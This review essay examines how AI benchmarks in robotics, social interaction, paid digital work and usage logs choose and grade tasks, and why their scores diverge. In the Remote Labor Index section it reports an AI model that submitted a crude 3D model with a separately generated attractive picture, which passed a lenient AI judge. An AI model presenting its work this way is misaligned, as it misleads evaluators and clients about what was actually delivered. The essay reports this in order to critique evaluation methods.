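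For 14 tasks that the policy did badly, the team handed control to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.64 compared with the policy's 0.11. The team had picked these tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in its own trials, so the gap would probably be smaller on tasks picked at random. The simulation also paused whenever Astra was thinking, as real events would not, and a typical trial took about 17 times as long as the events it simulated.

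On real hardware, success depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. The Shanghai team tried 12 tabletop tasks, 20 times each, and their policy succeeded in 58 percent of trials, compared with 27 percent for π0.5. The 27 percent is about double π0.5's success rate on RoboDojo's hardware tasks, although each team trained its own version of π0.5.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose language models on a pair of real robot arms. Each model attempted six tasks 20 times, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models earned 45 to 48 percent of the available credit but seldom finished a task. The limit on actions caused much of the shortfall. In work the paper cites, Astra succeeded at least 80 percent of the time in seven of eight set-ups with the same kind of arm, but it took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

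Scores in the study doubled about every 54 days (interval 36 to 60) between July and October 2026. This rate can't last, since one more doubling from 48 percent would bring the score to 96. It also can't be compared with the doubling time of METR's time horizons, which have no upper limit. Some failures had little to do with the models. In one task, the bottles stood so far away that the robot had to stretch its arms almost fully to reach them, and only six bottles ended up upright in 180 attempts.

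### Working with other people

Sotopia, the best-known test of social ability in language models, has two characters talk to each other. Each has a private goal, such as selling a chair for a good price or borrowing money without spoiling a friendship. The model being tested plays one character, and a language model usually plays the other too. Another model grades the conversation on criteria such as whether the character reached its goal and how the relationship changed.

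Using a language model as the conversation partner makes social situations easy to repeat, but the simulated partner may behave in ways a real person would not. It may give in to polite wording, explain its feelings too readily, or forgive a broken promise because the breach has no consequences for it. A model that has learned to get on with other language models could then score well and still annoy people.

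In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem by writing the difficult partner's lines in advance. Their benchmark has 240 tasks drawn from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and negotiation datasets. Each model does a task alone with all the facts, then in a team where everyone behaves well, then in a team where a scripted colleague causes trouble. Language models label the tested model's messages, the label determines the colleague's next line, and a program checks the final result. A task counts only if the model can do it alone, so a low score should reflect poor teamwork rather than a lack of knowledge.

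The five leading models almost always reported misconduct and refused unsafe shortcuts. They did much worse when a colleague on their own side demanded too much and threatened to walk out, reaching the best deal for the team in only 14 percent of these conflicts. General ability helped, since the leading models had the highest overall scores, but the teamwork scores of models with nearly equal ability differed by up to 11 points. The models ranked quite differently on conflict, where Nemotron 3 Ultra, second from last overall, scored highest of all 18. This may be partly because holding firm without reaching the best deal earned half marks.

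Scripts make the test fair but also make the colleague predictable. He can respond only in ways that Wu and colleagues wrote, and the whole relationship lasts three to eight rounds of conversation. Trust between a nurse and a patient, or a manager and a team, builds over months, and people remember who let them down. As in many other benchmarks, a task could also be included only if code could check its outcome.

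Robotics researchers at least measure how far their simulators differ from reality. An equivalent test for social skills would have the same models negotiate with simulated partners and with paid volunteers over several weeks, then compare the two rankings. If the rankings differed, a higher score against simulated partners would be poor evidence that a model had become easier to work with.

### Moravec's paradox and Polanyi's

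Moravec's paradox is an older idea about which tasks should be hard for machines. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He suggested that evolution had refined the senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and only seems difficult.

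In 2014, the economist David Autor built on Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. He hypothesized that tasks are hard to automate when people can't explain how they do them. Programmers could automate bookkeeping, he argued, because people could state its rules, which they couldn't do for cleaning a hotel room or persuading a client.

Moravec's observation still describes 2026 fairly well. Wu and colleagues mention that AI agents have put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, while in the tests by Leet and colleagues a leading model squeezed the cap of a pen so that it shot out of reach. The results of Zhang and colleagues show a similar divide within robotics. They ran GPT-6 Astra, which had no robot-specific training for the test, on all of RoboDojo's simulated tasks and compared it with 40 specialized policies, of which DM0.5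 was the best:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Changed scenes and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** |

Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was understanding what to do. It arranged blocks to form the largest possible number in 60 percent of attempts, while every specialized policy succeeded in less than 5 percent. But it almost never built a tower of blocks, which one policy did 79 percent of the time. Astra's lead also depends on how the tasks are weighted. The specialized policies had no demonstrations for the unfamiliar instructions, and if those tasks were excluded, DM0.5 would beat Astra by 23.7 percent to 20.4.

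Moravec's explanation is less certain than his observation. Physical skill may instead lag because training data are scarce and trials are slow, in which case the gap could close quickly with more data or faster trials. Developers have enormous amounts of text to train on, while RoboDojo provided about 21 hours of simulated demonstrations. The best score by a specialized policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks rose from 8.8 percent in early July to 19.3 percent by 10 September.

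Driving is the clearest case of a physical skill that machines have acquired. Economists used to cite turning across oncoming traffic as a task no programmer could reduce to rules. Alphabet's Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. That took well over a decade, a great deal of money and detailed maps of the areas served. Success at driving is also weak evidence that robots can do kitchen work such as washing dishes, which requires handling objects rather than avoiding them.

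Driving also counts against the simple form of Autor's hypothesis. As Autor recognized, engineers no longer need to state the rules of a skill if they can train a system on examples of it. The policy that builds towers learned from demonstrations, so nobody had to explain in words how to let go of a block. Zhang and colleagues found that a description could even lower performance. In one set of trials, Astra succeeded 22.9 percent of the time without help, 17.9 percent after seeing images of one successful example, and 12.9 percent after reading the same example as text. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that did not fit the new scene.

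A weaker version of the hypothesis remains plausible. Wei's verifier's rule implies that a skill should remain hard to train when people judge it by a standard they can't fully put into words. This predicts slow progress on comforting a grieving customer and faster progress on gripping a tomato.

### Do text scores say anything about physical performance?

Many robot policies start from a vision-language model, which is trained to answer questions about images. If general ability carried over, a model that answered more questions correctly should also control a robot better. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this by attaching the same small control module to nine such models, training each on the same robot data, and comparing the models' question-answering scores with their success in three simulated benchmarks.

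The models' general test scores were closely related to their robot performance on Calvin, but had no apparent relation to it on SimplerEnv or Libero. KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine models, did worst on Calvin and best on SimplerEnv. Performance fell sharply when the researchers kept the image-processing part of the models fixed during robot training. Extra training on questions about robot scenes did not help. Policies built without any pretrained model did very badly, so the general training is useful, even though the test scores are a poor guide to how much it helps.

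Noise may hide some of the relation. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 trials, so its margin of error is about 10 points, and the nine models' scores ranged only from 45 to 60 percent. Noise is less likely to explain the Libero results, which come from 500 trials per model. *Robobench* (2025) looked for more specific predictors in eight models and found that perception scores correlated with success on Calvin, while the best predictor on Libero was knowledge of how objects can be used. With only eight models and several abilities compared, one or two strong correlations could easily arise by chance.

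Some robot tests can barely detect the effect of language ability. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained without instructions that had a 44.6 percent success rate on 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for one that received them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the visible objects were enough to identify the task.

There is less evidence on language models that control a robot directly. On RoboDojo, Astra's success rate was about 25 times that of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, with the same controls. Leet and colleagues found that newer models usually did better. Their results would therefore probably correlate strongly with scores on a text benchmark, but release date alone could produce that correlation. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative, provided each had a few hundred physical trials.

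## Tests built from broad samples of paid work

A benchmark builder can also start with a list of jobs, draw tasks from it, and decide later how to grade them. Grading then tends to be slower and more expensive, but the builder can use the list to see how much each filter removes. Four recent tests of computer work start from such a list, although one still includes only tasks that a program can check.

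### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

The broadest of these tests comes from FutureTech, a research group at MIT. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, began with 18,786 task statements from O*NET. They had GPT-4 select the tasks on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10 percent, which left 11,768. For each task, GPT-5 then wrote examples of about 150 words that a model could answer in text without other material. In one example, the model must prepare three bills for a restaurant table of five, given what they ordered and separate tax rates for food and alcohol.

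The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which were told to write no more than 700 words. The graders had at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then rated answers from five models on a scale of 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient, without edits. An 8 means it matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 means it is better than that.

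Mertens and colleagues published preliminary results in March 2026 and a revision in July:

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Change in log-odds of success when a task is ten times as long | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| The same change from a base of 60% | −7.6 points | −6.6 points |
| Success rate in legal work | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Success rate in installation, maintenance and repair | 72.5% | 69.0% |
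| Projected success rate on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a 60 percent success rate, they are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Subtracting 0.27 gives about 0.14, or a success rate of about 53 percent.

In the July data, 60 percent of answers earned at least a 7, about 50 percent at least an 8, and 27 percent a 9. These averages include old and small models. The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The projections assume that progress continues at this pace, so Mertens and colleagues treat them as an upper bound.

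Legal work had the lowest success rate of the 22 job families in July, and repair had the highest. The study tested only the parts of repair work that a model can do in text, so this does not mean AI is better at repairing boilers than at practising law. Both rates also moved towards the average between March and July, probably because the early ones came from few ratings (120 for repair and 250 for legal work).

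The screening also affects the overall success rate. If models failed at every task that GPT-4 screened out, a 60 percent success rate on the remaining tasks would mean success on about 38 percent of the whole O*NET list. The July data cover only 57.6 percent of the eligible tasks. In March, Mertens and colleagues warned that their sample probably contained too many occupations that are easy to survey, and that those that are harder to survey may be harder to automate.

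### A flat curve where METR found a steep one

Mertens and colleagues also refitted the data from METR's original time-horizon study of software and research tasks. In that data, making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 1.08. A success rate of 60 percent would fall by 26 percentage points, about four times the drop in their own data.

The slope affects how workers would experience progress. If the curve is steep, models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, success rates increase gradually on both short and long tasks, like a rising tide.

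The slope also affects doubling times. In the July data, the leading models' log-odds of success rose by about 0.41 a year, and their slope was −0.31 per tenfold increase in task length. Dividing 0.41 by 0.31 gives 1.33 powers of ten, so the length of task that models complete at a given success rate grew about 22-fold a year, or doubled every 2.7 months. With METR's slope of −1.08, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 9.5 months. Because a short doubling time can come from a flat curve as well as from fast progress, Mertens and colleagues prefer to report changes in success rates.

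Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference in slope. METR's suite includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed its slope (−0.99). Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They suspect that the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks are more deterministic. The field alone can't be the reason, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in their data was only −0.29.

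The sampling may have flattened the curve, because a long task could enter the study only if GPT-5 could fit everything a model needed into a short description. This excluded long tasks that involve hundreds of documents or a large body of code, which are probably among the hardest for models.

The grading may also have flattened the curve. An experienced waiter can see that a bill charges the wrong amount for the calamari. But one of the week-long tasks asks for a nine-month programme to train future supervisors at a factory, and nobody can tell from a 700-word plan whether the programme would work. Raising the required rating does not make the curve steeper (the slope is −0.26 for ratings of at least 8 and −0.21 for a 9), so the problem is not that the required rating was too low. But graders would miss flaws they cannot see whatever rating was required.

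The most important difference is probably that the MIT tasks don't require multi-step action. In METR's tasks, a model has to run commands and build on its earlier results, so one mistake can ruin everything after it. In the MIT study, it writes a single answer, with no files or tools. A derivation by Mertens and colleagues shows why this could flatten the curve. Suppose a task that takes a person time T requires N₀ × T^γ dependent steps, and let σ be the spread, on a logarithmic scale, of the number of steps a model can complete before a fatal error. The slope is then −γ/σ. If every answer is at most 700 words, the number of steps a model must get right may hardly grow with T, which would make γ close to zero and the curve nearly flat.

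The study is therefore good evidence that models can write acceptable text for a very wide range of occupations. It is much weaker evidence that they can do a week's work, because a plan for the supervisor programme is only a small part of what a training specialist produces in a week.

### GDPval and its extension

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on producing finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP and chose the digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o classed at least 60 percent of its O*NET tasks, by weight, as digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own past work, and a typical task takes an expert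 seven hours.

Besides manual work, the sampling frame leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each occupation contributes 30 tasks, so a small occupation counts as much as one that employs millions.

An expert from the occupation grades each task by comparing the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6 percent of the 220 public tasks. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026.

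Developers can study the public tasks, and Mercor has since built a held-out extension. The five models on its leaderboard score 78.6 to 86.0 percent on the original tasks but 57.8 to 65.3 percent on the extension. The drop is 13 points for Fable 5 and 27 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks. The new tasks may also be harder, and Mercor again has a commercial interest in finding a gap. However, Fable 5 goes from last of the five on the original tasks to first on the extension. Harder tasks alone would not obviously change the ranking, but different amounts of tuning could. Whatever the cause, a score of 85 percent on the public tasks does not carry over to new tasks of the same general kind, let alone to the 44 occupations.

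### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used the job categories of the freelance platform Upwork as their sampling frame, which they considered more suitable than O*NET for self-contained freelance projects. Of Upwork's 64 categories, 43 met their criteria and 23 appear in the final benchmark. They bought past projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each and kept 240 projects in all, including some from outside Upwork. The projects had taken professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours. One project required a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds.

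The benchmark excludes physical work, teamwork, dealing with clients, and work whose quality shows only later, such as improving a website's search ranking. Evaluators also had to be able to view the result in a web browser, which ruled out desktop software and, as Brand and Burnham note, tilted the benchmark towards multimedia. Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing because AI could already do many of the projects. They also dropped most legal work because it involved personal information.

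Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. They agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. Almost all the work fails, and two people who each rejected 97 percent of it at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. The audits are more reassuring, since Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50.

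In October 2025 the best AI agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the figure was about 16 percent by July 2026. Fable 5 achieved that score. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it was tested on only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. The latest scores, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects Fable 5's would run from about 11 to 20 percent.

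The test conditions have also become more generous. The first models usually had an hour and at most $30 of computing per project. Newer ones get up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 (or $150 for Fable 5), and a second agent that criticizes drafts. These changes probably explain some of the rise but not most of it, since Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75 percent after the developers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

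The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the human results for earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model with an attractive picture it had made separately with an image generator, and a judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch.

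Success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly, although the projects need many steps and the evaluators are strict. Lenient grading and single answers therefore can't be the only causes of flat curves like the MIT study's. Another cause may be that long and short projects are different kinds of work. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Comparing long and short projects of the same kind would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the kind of work, but the benchmark has only about ten projects per category. Success rates are also so low that they have little room to fall.

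### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Agents' Last Exam* to be as broad as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index without relying on human graders. Their group, led from the University of California, Berkeley, used O*NET and the US government's occupational classification to define 55 fields of mainly digital work. More than 250 professionals contributed, often submitting projects they had already completed. The benchmark now has 1,490 tasks, about a tenth of which are public.

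A task qualifies only if its result can be checked. Designing a role-playing game does not qualify, because there is nothing to compare the result with. The requirement therefore replaces this design job with the job of copying an existing game, which a program can check by comparing the maps and characters with the original. Many tasks also have a condition that the model must meet to earn any credit. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would hit something, however accurate the finished part would be.

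The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed 24.0 percent of the public tasks. This figure replaces the 26.2 percent that PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July. The combination passed 38.1 percent of the tasks in the easiest tier and none of the 38 in the hardest. The zero is less informative than it looks, because that tier's tasks were chosen for being the hardest. It passed 22.7 percent of the middle tier, which is a better guide to the whole frame because it includes at least one task from each of the 55 fields. The same combination scores 82 percent on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks.

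### Why the scores are so far apart

Two Anthropic models have results on all of these tests except the MIT study, which stopped at models from August 2025:

| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | 78.6% | 84.5% |
| GDPval, Mercor's extension | 65.3% | 58.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, using Claude Code | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | 8.3% |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which models do well. The Remote Labor Index leaves out content writing and has many projects in video, 3D design and architecture, where models are weaker. Both are samples of digital work skewed in opposite directions.

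Scores also depend on the standard for success. In the MIT study, the same answers score 60 percent if they must be sufficient and 27 percent if they must be superior. In the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, Codex earned 64.7 percent of the available credit but passed only 38.1 percent of the tasks. GDPval's comparisons also raise weak models' scores, because experts agreed on which piece of work was better only 71 percent of the time. If all the disagreement came from random mistakes in choosing between two options, each expert would be wrong about 18 percent of the time, and a model whose work was always worse would still win that share of comparisons. Such a model would score close to zero on the Remote Labor Index.

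The software around a model can also greatly affect its score. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 passed 7.2 percent of the tasks when run in Codex and 20.5 percent when run in OpenClaw. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model usually matters about three times as much as the choice of software, but two tests often differ in both software and time limit.

Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes. Researchers could find out by grading one set of results in several ways. For example, GDPval's experts could compare models' work on the Remote Labor Index projects with the freelancers' work. If they still preferred the models' work only about 15 percent of the time, most of the gap would come from the choice of work.

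### Which filters survive

These tests have relaxed the limit on task length most. GDPval tasks take people hours, and some projects in the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam take weeks. The MIT study also includes week-long tasks, but their length is based on workers' estimates. Three of the tests don't use an answer key, while Agents' Last Exam requires something close to one. Grading is still cheap in Agents' Last Exam and, to some extent, in the Remote Labor Index, whose evaluators spend about 11 minutes on each result. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index still leave out work because it is confidential. The MIT study avoids this problem by inventing its cases.

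All four tests still require that the work be done on a computer and that a written brief contain everything the model needs. None requires a model to deal with a real client or colleague. Agreement among the four would therefore be weak evidence about work that doesn't meet these requirements. A complete brief probably raises scores, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when given less context.

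One GDPval task is close to the loss adjuster's job. In it, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to write a report on an insurance claim, using images and reports from two field investigators. The model has to make sense of the evidence, but other people have already chosen it, as with the photographs of the flooded kitchen.

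## Records of real use as a sample of tasks

A researcher can take tasks from a usage log, which records what people ask AI systems to do, instead of starting from a list of jobs. These requests are known to be realistic because people made them. But users decide which tasks enter the log, and they don't choose them at random.

### How a conversation becomes data

Suppose the owner of the flooded kitchen pastes her insurer's offer into a chatbot and asks for a letter disputing it. The conversation contains her address and policy number, so the company that runs the chatbot can't publish it and would rather not have staff read it.

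In 2024 Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system that sorts such conversations without people reading them. A language model first summarizes what each user wanted and leaves out personal details, so the kitchen conversation might become "dispute an insurance settlement". Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to group the summaries. A language model then names each group and sorts the groups into broader categories. Clio discards groups with too few users because a rare request could identify someone, but this also removes the most unusual tasks.

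Anthropic also has a language model match conversations to O*NET tasks for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. Researchers can then compare a log with employment figures and with benchmarks, but the matching can assign a request to a job that nobody involved holds. The homeowner's letter, for example, might count as a paralegal's work. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify users' jobs.

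Outsiders can't check these labels against the original conversations, but anyone can read the conversations in two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 language models, mostly from a website where visitors compare chatbots. WildChat (2024) contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in return for letting researchers record their chats. Both collections are now old, and their users weren't typical. Those in LMSYS-Chat-1M were hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models, and those in WildChat were probably people who wanted GPT-4 without paying for it.

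### What people ask for

The largest study of ChatGPT's consumers is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI. They used a language model to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up nearly 80 percent, and programming about 4 percent. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in about a year.

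People use Claude more for work. In the June index, which covers Claude's chat service and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, personal use makes up around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Explanations are the most common type of output (17 percent), followed by documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). Code and other technical work together account for about a sixth. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta report that found shopping to be the most common use of Muse, Meta's assistant.

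Computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30 percent of Claude use. Their share of US employment is 4 percent by Anthropic's figures and 7.6 percent by Wang and colleagues'. In the 43 agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied, these occupations received 45 percent of the matches. Claude's log therefore over-represents computing relative to employment, though less than those benchmarks do, and ChatGPT's consumer log seems hardly to over-represent it at all. Reweighting a benchmark by "real use" would give a different result with each provider's log.

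Business use differs from consumer use even among customers of one AI company. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations on Claude.ai with traffic from businesses that connect their own software to the model. iAfrica reports that the study covered a million of each, and the ten most common tasks made up nearly a quarter of the consumer conversations and almost a third of the business traffic. By February 2026, according to The Decoder, the top ten tasks' share of consumer conversations had fallen to 19 percent, so consumers were spreading their requests over more tasks.

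The date of a sample matters too. Until June, each edition of the index used a sample from a single week. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample that included that day would have greatly exaggerated how much tax work people give Claude.

### Users choose the tasks

People tend to bring a chatbot the tasks they expect it to do well and to stop bringing the ones it has failed. This alone can make a model look as if it is improving. Suppose 200 people each have one task that recurs every month. Half of the tasks are easy for the model, which succeeds at 90 percent of them, and half are hard, with a success rate of 30 percent. A person comes back the following month only if the model succeeded. The expected numbers are:

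| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Successes | Success rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 60% |
| Month 2 | 90 | 30 | 90 | 75% |
| Month 3 | 81 | 9 | about 76 | 84% |

The model hasn't changed, and it would still succeed at 60 percent of the original tasks. The log shows a gain of 24 points because most of the people with hard tasks have given up.

The error can also go the other way. If a new model succeeds at 95 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, people may hear about it and start bringing it four hard tasks for every easy one. Its logged success rate would then be 67 percent, well below the old model's 84, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

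The strength of this selection is hard to measure because records of use omit the tasks people don't give to AI. Anthropic's June survey of Claude users gives a hint. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic says this is consistent with managers using Claude for things other than management, and many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. Part of the gap may come from how sessions were labelled, because a manager's email looks much like anyone else's.

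EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a similar pattern in science. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of 207,049 research sessions, and 48.1 percent of the sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6 percent of their time on it. The scientists it surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. If the time estimate is right, a log weighted by sessions gives too much weight to data analysis, the part of research that is easiest to hand to a computer.

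Users also cut their work into pieces that suit the model. The homeowner may ask for an outline of her letter, correct a date, ask for a firmer second paragraph and then delete a sentence herself. The log may record this as one successful letter, though she did part of the work. In the June index, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt.

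This probably helps to explain a puzzling result in the January report. Appel and colleagues estimated how long each logged task would take a person and calculated the task length at which Claude succeeded half the time. That length was about 3.5 hours in business traffic and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, while METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, was roughly two hours. In METR's tests, nobody corrects the model halfway, and the model can't decline a task that looks unpromising. The 19-hour figure comes from selected people using Claude on selected tasks, so it is not a better estimate of METR's time horizon.

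Selection affects who keeps using a model as well as which tasks they bring to it. PPC Land reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for task type, model and country. They may have learned to write better requests. But people for whom Claude worked badly are also more likely to have left before six months, and controlling for task type doesn't remove that effect. Following the same people from their first week would help separate these two explanations.

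The people whose use is logged are not a representative sample of workers. Women made up 12 percent of the respondents whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude, and they used Claude Code less than men in similar occupations. Jobs in transport, food preparation and construction are under-represented in the survey and in Claude sessions. Users in lower-income countries tend to hand over whole tasks more often, even after Anthropic adjusts for the mix of tasks. The ChatGPT study covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out companies that pay for business accounts.

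### Whether the task succeeded

A log usually ends when the user stops typing. The homeowner may have stopped because the letter was good, or because she gave up and rang a friend who is a solicitor. She finds out weeks later whether the insurer raised its offer, so the log doesn't record the result.

Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the user's next message. Chatterji and colleagues had a model classify whether that message showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Better models probably account for part of that rise, but disappointed users taking their hard tasks elsewhere would produce the same trend. The next message is also poor evidence about mistakes the user hasn't noticed, since the homeowner may well thank the chatbot for a letter that cites a clause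 that isn't in the policy.

Anthropic instead produced the success rates in its January edition, like the other new measures, by asking Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), an unofficial copy of the announcement, gives a success rate of 66 percent for tasks that need a college education. Claude can check whether the letter answers the request, but it has no access to the insurer's reply. It may also miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

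Readers sometimes treat even weaker measures as evidence of success. The June index found that 93 percent of conversations produced some output, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) reported this as 93 percent of conversations "producing useful outcomes". Anthropic's classifier had recorded the type of output Claude produced, whether or not it was useful.

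Asking users how the AI's work turned out would give better data, but users are running short of time to check that work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. A company could instead ask a random sample of users, a few weeks later, whether the AI's work had served its purpose. This would cost little, although users for whom it had might be more likely to answer.

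### From millions of requests to a hundred tasks

Benchmark designers can also use a log as a sampling frame. They then know that somebody wanted each kind of task done, but they still have to find a way to grade it.

Alibaba's international trading platform built RealReplicaBench from conversations on Accio, its AI service for online merchants. According to *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, by the Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克, the team extracted about 200,000 workflows from 1.6 million complete conversations and condensed them into about 2,000 tasks of high commercial value. It then kept the 107 tasks that it could reproduce and whose results it could judge. These two requirements, which also shape ordinary benchmarks, removed about 95 percent of the tasks the team considered valuable.

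The surviving tasks are much messier than exam questions. In one, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to order aluminium laptop stands that day. The model must work out the final specification from ten of the emails, find the cheapest qualified supplier out of 20, flag three emailed attempts to redirect payment, and draft a reply. A program then runs 42 checks, in 23 groups, on the mailbox, drafts, calendar and a summary file. The model gets no credit if it fails any group. No supplier answers the draft, so the task ends before any negotiation could begin.

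In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 completed 65 of the 107 tasks (60.7 percent), and Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third place with 53 (49.5 percent). Two models passed more than half the tasks when run with the open-source program Pi, and six did when run with Accio's own software. According to 钛媒体's *Accio开源首个真实电商Agent基准测试*, Accio released a benchmark called CommerceAgentBench in September. It also has 107 tasks drawn from 1.6 million conversations, so it is probably the same set under a new name.

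ShellBench, published in November by the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners, starts from 10,456,576 requests to personal AI assistants, made by users who had agreed to share their data for research. Koc and colleagues clustered the requests much as Clio does and took the largest 250 clusters. Given 100 requests from each, GPT-6.1 Sol classified 233 clusters as coherent and generated a typical scenario for each of these. Developers then invented a workspace of files, emails and simulated applications for a scenario, and reviewers accepted or rejected the result. The benchmark has 100 tasks, so most of the 233 scenarios have no task.

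The developers thus wrote the tasks on topics determined by the ten million requests. Taking the largest clusters leaves out rare requests, as Clio's privacy rule does. Counting all 100 tasks equally also discards information about how common each request is, which is the main thing a log provides. The review also covered difficulty, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Koc says the team wanted a good distribution of tasks that gave "good signals" about the models, which a common request that every model handles well does not give.

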